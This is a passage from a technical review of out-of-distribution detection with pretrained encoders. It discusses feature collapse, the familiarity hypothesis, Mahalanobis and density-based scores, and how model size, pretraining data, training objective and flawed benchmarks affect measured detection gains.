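The lower bound stops different inputs from sharing the same features, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, one deep-kernel method had an AUROC of 49.8% without the constraint and 95.9% with it. A second method's AUROC rose from 87.6% to 95.8%. But the unconstrained networks were VGG-19s and the constrained ones were Wide ResNets, so the constraint wasn't the only difference.

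*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) gives two conditions for uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data: the features must preserve distances between inputs, and the output layer must respond to distances between features. The second condition isn't enough by itself, because features can still collapse underneath a distance-aware output layer, as *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) reports. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) adds that networks with such distance constraints may still discard useful information, depending on the distance metric. This is a serious problem for images, because pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing.

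Pretraining might prevent collapse in a different way, by training the network to represent more distinctions. A network that has learned to tell wolves from foxes probably has features for muzzles, and it may still have them when someone later uses it to separate cats from trucks.

To check for collapse, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) compares how densely ID features surround each ID and each OOD input. If the two sets of densities don't overlap, there is no collapse. They can overlap without collapse, though, because two points on opposite sides of a class centre can have the same density.

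Li and colleagues tested more directly whether a network's features contain the difference between ID and OOD images, by training a linear classifier on features from both. They ran this test on twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet alone to the largest DINOv2 model. With ImageNet as ID data and a set of similar but unfamiliar classes (ImageNet-OOD) as OOD data, larger pretrained networks retained more of the difference, but progress was very slow. Even on the largest model, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below 100%.

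### Why confidence scores improve too

Retained features help distance scores more obviously than confidence scores. In the dog example, cats and trucks have the same average muzzle length, so an ideal classifier gives muzzles no weight. Its confidence that the dog is a cat is the same whether or not the network kept that feature. This fits the results on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the pretrained ViT beat the Wide ResNet by about 21 points with the Mahalanobis distance but only 12 with MSP. However, retained features don't readily explain the 12-point gain with MSP.

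*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that confidence scores detect novelty by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The logit for class $c$ is a weighted sum of features, $f_c(x)=\sum_j w_{cj}z_j$. Many features are active when a certain pattern is present and close to zero otherwise. A novel object has fewer of the patterns that the classifier associates with any known class, so even its highest logit tends to be low.

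In a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had about ten features with activations above 1, while images of the other four classes had about six such features. Dietterich and Guyer then trained a classifier on eight classes of everyday objects and tested it on seven others. To find which features described the object rather than the background, they blurred the object in each picture of a familiar class and recorded which activations changed.

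For the novel picture with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that count against the class and are normally inactive when the object is visible accounted for another 1.1. All other features that depended on the object contributed less than 0.2. Over all 857 novel pictures, the object features that count in favour of a class explained almost all the variation in the novelty score.

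Dietterich and Guyer conclude that better detection requires more specific object features, which novel classes don't activate. Pretraining on thousands of categories could plausibly produce them. An unfamiliar vehicle activates a feature that responds to any set of wheels, but may not activate one that responds to a particular kind of wheel. More specific features would raise the AUROC of both MSP and distance scores.

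The hypothesis also predicts that detection can fail when a novel object has all the expected features of a known class plus something new, because nothing familiar is missing. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the pretrained encoder doesn't capture. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a related problem, in which a classifier confidently mistakes a novel class for a very similar known one.

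### The shape of the feature space

Small activations help a detector that uses the highest logit, but they can make the Mahalanobis distance less reliable. Müller and Hein explain why. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in about a thousand dimensions, nearly all their lengths would be close to $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}$, because variations in so many directions average out. In several pretrained networks, the lengths vary much more than this, both within and between classes.

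Because all classes share one covariance matrix, widely spread classes also make the distance to compact ones too small. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 2 and 10 along some direction. The pooled variance is $(4+100)/2=52$. A novel input 10 units from the centre of the compact class along that direction is five standard deviations away by that class's own spread, but only 1.4 by the pooled spread.

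Müller and Hein found that novel images with short feature vectors systematically passed as familiar in a SwinV2 transformer. Plain synthetic images, such as a completely black one, often have short feature vectors. The SwinV2 detector failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, where failing meant missing at least 10% of them. After scaling every feature vector to length 1, it failed none. On NINCO, a set of novel images that researchers checked for ImageNet objects, its misses fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. ("Missed" again means accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.)

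Pretraining may help partly by giving features better-behaved lengths. Müller and Hein tested several networks with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, so their results can be used to check this. The table gives the average percentage of OOD images missed across five datasets, with ImageNet as ID data. In each cell, the first figure is without ImageNet-21k pretraining and the second is with it.

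| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 → 41.7 | 54.2 → 33.6 | 44.6 → 24.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 58.8 → 36.5 | 46.3 → 25.0 | 37.5 → 21.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 62.4 → 43.4 | 47.9 → 41.6 | 40.1 → 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B | 59.7 → 55.9 | 51.5 → 39.8 | 46.7 → 32.5 |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 64.3 → 46.5 | 49.6 → 25.7 | 48.0 → 28.3 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduced misses by an average of 17 points for the Mahalanobis distance, both with and without the correction for length, so pretraining can't help mainly by fixing problems with the lengths. In the SwinV2 model, those problems hid more than half of the benefit. MSP, which doesn't use distances, also improved by an average of 17 points. The two versions of a network may differ in other training details, but the pattern suggests that pretraining mostly improves the information in the features, which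 several scores can use.

Feature lengths matter more for explaining why some pretrained networks do better than others. The last row shows a ViT trained with a particular combination of augmentation and regularisation. Its feature lengths were already close to those of a Gaussian, and scaling them made the pretrained version slightly worse.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for a more general measure of the geometry that could be computed from ID data alone. They combined two quantities. The first is the local intrinsic dimension, which estimates in how many directions the data vary around a point $z$. With $r_j$ as the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, it is

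$$m(z)=-\Big[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j(z)}{r_k(z)}\Big]^{-1}$$

They averaged this over the dataset, with $k=50$. The second is the slope $s$ of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances along each direction, ordered from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that members of a class differ mainly along a few directions.

Pretrained models with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to miss fewer OOD images under several versions of the Mahalanobis distance. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the two quantities compensate for each other, because features that vary in few directions need very compact classes, while features that vary in many directions give novel inputs more ways to stand out. That may explain why neither quantity is sufficient alone, but not why a lower product should be better.

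They also tried changing the geometry directly by replacing each feature vector $z$ with $z/\lVert z\rVert^\beta$. Setting $\beta=0$ changes nothing, and $\beta=1$ gives Müller and Hein's correction. For each network, they computed $m|s|$ over a range of $\beta$ and chose the value at the most pronounced turning point. Over twelve networks, average misses were 37.2% with no scaling, 36.0% with $\beta=1$ and 35.3% with the chosen value.

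The turning point was usually a maximum, so within one network the rule usually picks the highest value of a product that should be low when comparing networks. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the two relationships need not agree, but the mismatch makes it hard to accept the product as a cause of good detection. It seems safer to treat the product as a useful diagnostic.

The analysis of variances found that networks pretrained on large, diverse collections had richer variation within each class than networks trained on smaller ones. We would expect this if pretraining preserves information that the task's labels don't require.

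### Classes the model has already learned

The remaining explanation is that a network pretrained on roughly 21,000 labelled categories may have already learned the "novel" class as one of them. The detector would then only have to check whether an image belongs to a category outside the user's list.

This explanation overlaps with the one based on collapse, since learning to recognise dogs is one way to acquire features for muzzles. They differ in how much of the benefit should extend to classes missing from the pretraining data. Suppose someone replaced every dog image in that data with an image of something else. Most of the benefit should survive if it comes from retaining general features, because wolves and foxes also require features for muzzles, but most should disappear if it comes from prior exposure to dogs. Under the geometric account, the benefit should also survive, as long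 as the ID features kept roughly the same shape.

The closest thing to direct evidence is a comparison of 54 image models by Li and colleagues, who used MSP with ImageNet as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data. Among weaker models, AUROC rose roughly in line with accuracy. Among the best ViT and ConvNeXt models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k had much higher AUROC than the others but nearly the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21k, so these pretrained models had very likely been trained on the OOD classes.

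This supports the exposure account, but pretraining on ImageNet-21k also means more images and more categories, which could also explain the result. The experiment with the Wide ResNet and Tiny ImageNet can't separate these explanations, because the researchers removed the *familiar* classes from the pretraining data. Fort and colleagues' DNA transformer was pretrained without any of the test OOD classes, but its architecture also differed from the baseline's. A decisive experiment would keep the architecture and the amount of data fixed and remove only the novel classes.

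### Do these scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach of detecting novelty with a classifier's features or confidence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An input is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the task data.
2. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features are from the training features. A confidence score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose.
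3. Either quantity can be high for an ID input and low for an OOD input.
4. A model trained only on the known classes has no reason to learn what separates them from everything else, and ID data can't reveal which features will matter for the novelties to come.

They conclude that the resulting errors are built into the approach, and that neither better scores nor larger models can fully remove them.

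The third claim holds for pretrained models too. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier's confidence in any one label is reasonably low. Across five networks, including the largest DINOv2 model, confidence scores barely separated such pictures from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of around 60%. In text, MSP missed 96% of the sentence pairs from SNLI when applied to a pretrained BART model fine-tuned on another collection of pairs, Multi-NLI. That example is weaker because both collections use the same three labels, so the shift is non-semantic.

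The fourth claim has two parts, and pretraining weakens the first. A pretrained model has learned from far more than the known classes, so it has features that the task doesn't require. Li and colleagues accept this and recommend extensive pretraining over many classes for anyone using a supervised detector. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP missed 77% of images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. This is a real improvement, but MSP is still a poor detector with the larger model.

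The evidence for the second part is stronger. Li and colleagues used examples from a given OOD dataset to select the principal components of the features that worked best on it. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average across four ImageNet networks. But the components that were best for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. Even for the largest models, ordinary scores still performed much worse than this informed selection.

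It may still be possible to close some of that gap without OOD examples. When Li and colleagues compared scores on the larger models, they did not include Müller and Hein's correction for length, which uses only ID data and reduced average misses from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 models.

A better fit to the ID data doesn't guarantee better detection. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, the fit got worse but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. With frozen RoBERTa features, however, Xu and colleagues had found that ignoring the covariance greatly reduced the AUROC. The effect of correcting for covariance therefore has to be measured for each kind of encoder.

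Li and colleagues go too far in calling part of the error "irreducible". They estimate this part from the AUROC of their linear classifier, on the grounds that no feature-based method could do better. But a linear classifier can fail where a distance score succeeds. For example, if ID features lie around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD features lie around −5 and +5 in equal numbers, no linear score beats an AUROC of 50%, while the distance from 0 separates the groups almost perfectly. The linear classifier leaves about five points of error for the largest DINOv2 model, and other methods might remove some of it.

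Methods that don't use classifiers also need assumptions about future novelties. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant. The informal reason is that, for any detector, novel inputs could all come from the region it scores as most familiar.

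Li and colleagues would prefer methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x\mid\text{ID})$, so estimating it also requires some assumption about what OOD inputs look like. Pretraining supplies an implicit assumption that the distinctions useful across a large general corpus will also set future novelties apart. This is reasonable for a new breed of dog, but much more doubtful for a manufacturing defect or a medical condition that hardly appears in the corpus.

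## Which matters most: model size, pretraining data or training objective?

Newer encoders tend to be larger than older ones, to be trained on more data, and to use a different training objective. Any of these changes could explain better detection, and few comparisons vary just one. Size is the easiest to isolate because developers often release the same kind of model in several sizes.

### Model size

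Barkley and colleagues tested frozen encoders in 59 combinations of an encoder and a detection task, 51 with images and eight with text. They used two detectors, neither of which needs labels. One is the label-free Mahalanobis distance, and the other, ReSCOPED, measures how the density of the ID features changes close to the new input:

1. Train a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, to remove noise from ID features. Such a model also gives an estimate of the gradient $g(z)=\nabla_z\log p(z)$, which points in the direction in which the density $p$ of the ID features rises fastest.
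2. Divide the squared length of the gradient by a measure of how the log-density curves around the input:

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert g(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\nabla_z g(z)}$$

3. Fit a smooth curve to the values of $T$ for ID examples. The novelty score is high when $T(z)$ is improbable under this curve, whether it is too high or too low.

For features from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $g(z)=-z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z)=\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. With $d=1{,}024$, nearly all ID points have a length close to 32 and a $T$ close to 1. A point of length 16 has $T=0.25$, so ReSCOPED flags it. By Mahalanobis distance, the same point appears more in-distribution than real ID points because it lies closer to the mean.

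The detectors also differ on inputs that fall between classes. Take the earlier example of two classes centred at −5 and +5, each with variance 1. A novel input at 0.1 has a Mahalanobis distance of almost zero. But the log-density curves upwards there, which makes the denominator negative and gives $T\approx-0.26$, a value that almost no ID input produces. (At exactly 0 the gradient vanishes, $T$ is 0, and ReSCOPED misses the input too.)

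The table gives the AUROC in percent for three sizes of DINOv3. Each cell lists the result for the Mahalanobis distance first, then for ReSCOPED. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD sets for it.

| ID data | OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 71.4 / 61.7 | 79.5 / 82.9 | 86.5 / 85.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 70.0 / 61.2 | 80.0 / 83.8 | 90.8 / 91.0 |
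| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 / 86.4 | 92.3 / 91.9 | 97.0 / 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.7 / 99.4 | 99.0 / 96.8 | 98.3 / 96.9 |

Larger models did much better on the near-OOD sets with both detectors. The large model reached 94.3% with ReSCOPED on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, close to what Fort and colleagues achieved with labels and full fine-tuning.

The larger model did worse on house numbers, however, with AUROC falling from 99.7% to 98.3%. If the scores followed Gaussians with equal variance, that drop would raise the false alarm rate at 95% detection from about 1% to about 9%. It is unclear why a larger model should be worse at such an easy task.

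The average gap between the two detectors on ImageNet-200 shrank from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then 0.5, although the same detector wasn't ahead throughout. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. That seems right for these two detectors, which both model the distribution of the features, but it doesn't follow that confidence scores would catch up too.

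The size comparison also depends on how Meta trained the smaller DINOv3 models. Judging by the checkpoint names, all three sizes probably learned from the same image collection. But Barkley and colleagues don't report whether the smaller models learned independently or through distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Distillation is plausible because DINOv3 has a 7-billion-parameter teacher. If Meta used it, the table compares how well networks of different sizes copy one large network, and small models trained independently might do worse. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) found that distillation alone improved detection in pairs of otherwise identical image classifiers.

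The results for text are less regular. Barkley and colleagues averaged the features of all tokens in each text, using three sizes of the language model Qwen3 and the older, much smaller BERT. Each cell again lists the Mahalanobis distance first and ReSCOPED second.

| Frozen encoder | CLINC150 requests | Film reviews (SST) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 / 81.5 | 96.5 / 80.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6 / 85.6 | 93.9 / 76.4 |
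| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7 / 86.1 | 93.4 / 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 / 90.0 | 95.1 / 94.9 |

Detection improved steadily with model size on CLINC150, where familiar and unfamiliar requests look alike. When the task was to distinguish film reviews from text from other sources, the performance of the Mahalanobis distance hardly changed with size, and BERT beat even the largest Qwen3. ReSCOPED gained 18.5 points with size on the same task, so the measured benefit of scale depended on the detector.

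Encoders of the same size can differ just as much. With the base-sized DINOv1, DINOv2 and DINOv3, the Mahalanobis AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 76.1%, 82.9% and 99.0%. On the harder task, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it was 89.5%, 95.2% and 92.3%, so DINOv2 did better than the newer DINOv3. The three generations differ in both data and training methods.

### Pretraining data

*In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, compared detection scores on networks with different kinds of pretraining. Müller and Hein (2024) followed this up in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* with 296 models, all ViT-Bs with one of two patch sizes. They included 222 models trained from scratch as image classifiers on either ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The other 74 started from CLIP. Because the 222 share an objective and the same grid of training settings,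 they allow a fairly clean comparison of the two pretraining datasets.

Pretraining on the larger dataset, ImageNet-21k, was clearly better. With the Mahalanobis distance, the best ImageNet-21k models missed less than 30% of the NINCO images. The models trained on ImageNet alone and the CLIP models all missed more than 40% with every score. The gain is consistent with the results for the paired networks in *Mahalanobis++*.

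However, many of the same detectors failed on far-OOD inputs. Müller and Hein also tested them on synthetic images that resemble various kinds of noise, which should be easy to reject. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Most ImageNet-21k models fine-tuned at a rate of 0.01 missed almost none of the synthetic images, but at 0.03 every model missed at least 30%.

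Classification accuracy did not predict which models failed. Some that failed were over 84% accurate on ImageNet, while others with about 79% accuracy rejected nearly all the synthetic images. Scoring by the highest logit avoided the problem but missed roughly 45% to 60% of NINCO images.

Müller and Hein recommend pretraining on ImageNet-21k with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), then fine-tuning at a low learning rate. They suspect that weight decay gives the features a useful structure and that the low learning rate preserves it. Their later correction for the length of the feature vectors might fix some of the failures on synthetic images, since it did so for a SwinV2 network.

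Galil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ImageNet-21k with a broader set of architectures. They examined 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, and built a separate test for each one:

1. Take the classes in ImageNet-21k and remove those that overlap with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including broader and narrower categories and parts of the same object.
2. For each remaining class, average the classifier's MSP confidence over 150 images. Higher confidence means that the class is harder to detect as novel.
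3. Rank the classes by this average and choose eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest to the hardest.
4. Compute the AUROC for each group, using 50 other images per class.

Detection was close to chance in the hardest group. One of the hardest classes was the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch, a familiar ImageNet class. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

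Galil and colleagues compared classifiers that had the same architecture and differed in training only in whether they were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Pretraining improved detection on average. It helped more than distillation in the easier groups but less in most of the harder ones.

The size of this benefit is hard to interpret. The OOD classes came from ImageNet-21k, so the pretrained classifiers had probably trained on many of them. Each classifier also has its own ranking of classes, so two classifiers at the same difficulty level are tested on different images. This makes the test fairer in one sense, since no single network's weaknesses define what is hard, but it also makes AUROCs harder to compare across classifiers.

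More data did not guarantee good detection either. A subset of ViTs beat all other architectures, but other ViTs did much worse with similar amounts of data. Accuracy was a better predictor, and its rank correlation with average AUROC was 0.65 across all 525 classifiers. Among the most accurate fifth, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43 for most difficulty levels.

ImageNet-21k has both more images and more classes than ImageNet, so these comparisons can't show whether quantity or diversity matters more. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) separated the two for a related problem. They trained convolutional networks on a subset of ImageNet and measured how well features from each layer could be used to classify images from other datasets. In many networks, the later layers had lost information that earlier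 layers still contained, much like the feature collapse discussed above.

Training on 100 classes instead of 10, with the total fixed at 10,000 images, greatly reduced this loss. Increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 700, with the number of classes fixed at 100, made relatively little difference. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images also helped, raising the accuracy of the final features from 64% to 78% of the best layer's accuracy across paired experiments.

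Larger networks could also do worse in this setting. Increasing the depth from 11 layers to 17 reduced the same measure from 89% to 69%. Harun and colleagues tested classification of new data, not detection of novel inputs, and their training sets were tiny by pretraining standards. Still, their results suggest that a more varied corpus may be more useful than a larger one of the same kind, and that a larger model may not help when the data are narrow.

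RoBERTa's lead over BERT on film reviews is also hard to attribute to either data or training procedure, because RoBERTa was trained on more text and with a revised procedure.

CLIP is the clearest evidence that the number of images isn't decisive. It was trained on hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet contains, yet in Müller and Hein's tests, its fine-tuned versions were often at most slightly better than models trained on ImageNet alone. Feature-based scores such as the Mahalanobis distance commonly missed over 90% of novel images when applied to these CLIP models. Müller and Hein attribute this to CLIP's objective, which compares the directions of feature vectors and may arrange the features in a way that doesn't suit these scores. The CLIP models were also fine-tuned differently, so the objective may not be the whole explanation.

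### Training objective

Masked image modelling, which applies the idea behind BERT to images, hides some patches of an image and trains the network to predict them. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is better for detection than learning to classify. A classifier can rely on a few patterns that separate its classes, whereas filling in missing patches requires a fuller representation of the image.

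In one paper's main comparison, a ViT with masked pretraining reached an AUROC of 98.3% at distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 using the Mahalanobis distance. Classification pretraining reached 93.5%, and MoCov3, a contrastive method without labels, reached 72.8%.

But the masked model had also been trained on ordinary classification with ImageNet-21k. Li and colleagues report results with and without that stage, and the comparison changes the interpretation considerably. The last row below is the model with classification pretraining alone, and the last two columns give AUROC in percent.

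| Masked pretraining | Classification on ImageNet-21k | Fine-tuning on ID data | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 42.2 | 62.9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 62.0 | 90.0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 83.7 | 94.6 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 93.5 | 98.6 |

Without the classification stage, the masked model was almost ten points worse than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100. Without any labels, it was worse than chance. Masked pretraining therefore seems useful alongside learning from labels, but not as a replacement for it. The result also counts against the argument that classification mainly teaches the network shortcuts, because adding a classification stage raised the AUROC from 83.7% to 98.3%.

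*MOODv2* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to ImageNet. BEiT, a masked model, had an average AUROC of 95.7% with a score that combines features and logits, compared with 77.7% for a supervised ViT and 61.3% for DINOv2.

The DINOv2 figure conflicts with a later study. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.7% for a frozen DINOv2 with the nearest-neighbour score, also with ImageNet as the ID data. Each study used four OOD sets, and both included iNaturalist and textures, on which the later study got 98.3% and 91.1%. If the earlier study had matched those two scores, its other two sets would have to average about 28%, far below chance, to give its overall average of 61.3%.

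The choice of OOD sets is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The detection score may explain some of it, but Zhao and colleagues got 89.4% from DINOv2 even with MSP. A more likely cause is how the two studies prepared the encoders. *MOODv2*'s procedure includes fine-tuning on the ID data, and an encoder that had learned ImageNet's labels would have a large advantage over one that had not. Until someone compares BEiT and DINOv2 after identical preparation, the 34-point gap between them is weak evidence about their objectives.

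Zhao and colleagues compared DINOv2 with other frozen ViT-B encoders, including DINOv1, several CLIP-style models, and MAE, which reconstructs masked images. With the nearest-neighbour score, DINOv2 missed 29.3% of OOD images on the standard ImageNet test and did much better than all the others. SigLIP, which learned from captions, missed 54.2%, even though they chose the best of four scores for each caption-trained model. None of those four scores compares images with class names the way MCM does, and MCM on CLIP missed only 42.7% in the same paper.

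On ImageNet-O and NINCO, DINOv2 missed 8.9% on average and SigLIP missed 77.2%. Surprisingly, DINOv2 did much better here than on the standard test, even though these sets are supposed to be harder. Müller and Hein's best fine-tuned models missed nearly 30% of NINCO, so DINOv2's result needs replication.

In a further test, Zhao and colleagues chose 1,000 classes at random from OpenImages, a large collection of labelled photographs, as ID data and another 1,000 as OOD data. DINOv2 missed 8.2% of the novel images, and the best CLIP-based method missed 9.9%. When the OOD classes were close relatives of the ID classes, the figures rose to 17.2% and 29.9%. CLIP's disadvantage was thus mostly on OOD classes that resembled the ID classes. Zhao and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because captions describe a picture as a whole, so training on them does little to make the encoder keep fine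 visual detail.

They attribute DINOv2's success to combining two objectives, masked prediction and self-distillation. This fits the CIFAR experiments, where masked training alone gave poor results. In this explanation, masking preserves detail, while labels or self-distillation organise the features so that related images lie close together.

That account has not been properly tested, because the encoders were trained on different image collections. The ranking of supervised pretraining among the objectives also varies. Fort and colleagues' supervised ViT beat the original DINO by about four points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. In Barkley and colleagues' tests, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a supervised ViT-B scored 86.9% against CIFAR-100, below all three DINO generations. Against house numbers, the same ViT-B scored 94.2%, well above DINOv1 and DINOv2 but below DINOv3.

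### How the evidence compares

No factor clearly matters most. Model size has the most direct evidence for close novelties, but its effect is inconsistent elsewhere. The benefit of pretraining on ImageNet-21k is well supported for supervised image models, although it may come from the variety of classes or from exposure to the novel classes. Differences between training objectives look larger than the effects of size or data, but they come from the least controlled comparisons. The detection score can matter as much as any of the three. With the same frozen DINOv2 model, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of OOD images and the energy score missed 52%.

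| Factor | Best evidence | Direction of effect | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Three sizes each of DINOv3 and Qwen3, from Barkley and colleagues | Larger models detect close novelties better; effects on easier tests are mixed | The smaller DINOv3 models may be imitations of a larger one |
| Pretraining data | ViT-B models with and without ImageNet-21k, from Müller and Hein; matched pairs of classifiers, from Galil and colleagues | Training on more images and classes reduces misses | Quantity and diversity increase together, and the corpus may contain the novel classes |
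| Training objective | Frozen encoders of one size, from Zhao and colleagues; masked training with and without labels, from Li and colleagues | Masked prediction helps when labels or self-distillation accompany it; caption training does worse on close novelties | Encoders differ in their data, use of labels and detection scores |

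## Are the measured gains real, or products of the benchmarks?

The gains from pretraining are mostly real, but benchmarks can exaggerate or hide them. A detector may score well because its encoder already learned the "novel" classes during pretraining, or because the novel images are sharper than the familiar ones. It may score badly because the images labeled novel contain familiar objects.

### Novel classes in the pretraining data

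The ideal test of class overlap would remove only the novel classes from the pretraining data. *OpenPatch* (2023) comes close, but it uses 3D scans of objects instead of photographs. It repeated the pretraining without any class that matched or was related to the ID or OOD classes. Detection got slightly worse, and the paper attributes most of the drop to the smaller number of training samples. This suggests that overlap matters little, but the experiment also removed the familiar classes and did not keep the amount of data fixed.

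For photographs, the closest evidence comes from splitting the test set. *In or Out?* reports results on NINCO separately for novel classes that appear in ImageNet-21k and those that don't. The table averages these results over the seven architectures tested both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. Each cell gives the percentage of OOD images missed, first without that pretraining and then with it. ("Missed" again means accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.)

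| Score | Novel classes in ImageNet-21k | Novel classes not in ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.9 → 55.0 | 72.5 → 65.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 67.8 → 54.3 | 61.7 → 40.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 60.6 → 47.3 | 56.5 → 42.6 |

If the gain came mainly from prior exposure, it should shrink in the last column. It does shrink with MSP, from about 14 points to 7, but it grows from 13 to 21 with the Mahalanobis distance and hardly changes with the relative distance. One of the two groups has only nine classes, and the groups differ in difficulty, so the exact differences mean little. Still, exposure to the exact classes does not easily explain the gain in distance scores, though exposure to related classes could contribute.

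Seeing a class in pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will detect it as out-of-distribution either. One NINCO class is the Galápagos fur seal, which resembles ImageNet's sea lion. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of these pictures "fur seal". Yet the best detector in the study, a pretrained ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet and used with the Mahalanobis distance, missed 98% of them.

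Overlap between the pretraining data and the OOD data can even make detection worse. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on encoders pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their OOD data included new images from 30 of those classes, excluding any that overlapped with the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and MSP as the score, a supervised ViT had an AUROC of 89.5% on these images. DINO had only 56.6%, even though its probe was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100. When the OOD data were CIFAR-10 images, the two encoders' AUROCs were within three points of each other.

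Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the encoders arrange the classes they have learned. Supervised pretraining pulls each class into a tight cluster, which tends to fall outside the regions that the probe assigns to CIFAR classes. Self-supervised pretraining leaves the images of a class more scattered, so some of them land inside those regions and get high confidence. They recommend scoring frozen features directly, for example by distance to the nearest neighbours, so that the probe's boundaries don't affect the score.

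### Familiar objects in the OOD test sets

Many test sets contain simpler errors. *In or Out?* checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet and counted those that showed an object from an ImageNet class.

| OOD test set | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' benchmark | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
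| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the "novel" class is a familiar one, such as "hayfield" in Places, which overlaps with ImageNet's "hay". In other cases, the picture also contains a familiar object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

Automatic filtering by class name misses many of these cases. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) describes a filter like that of Galil and colleagues, which removes "bear" because it is above ImageNet's "brown bear" in the WordNet hierarchy. But WordNet doesn't list "alley cat" above or below any of ImageNet's cat classes, so such a filter would keep it.

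These errors make a perfect detector look bad. It would accept 95% of the familiar objects in Places and so appear to miss about 57% of the dataset. On SSB-hard, if the mislabelled images get the same scores as ordinary ID images, even perfect separation of the rest gives an AUROC of only $1-0.416/2\approx79\%$. (That limit applies to the full ImageNet. With the 200-class subset that Barkley and colleagues used, fewer images contain a familiar object.)

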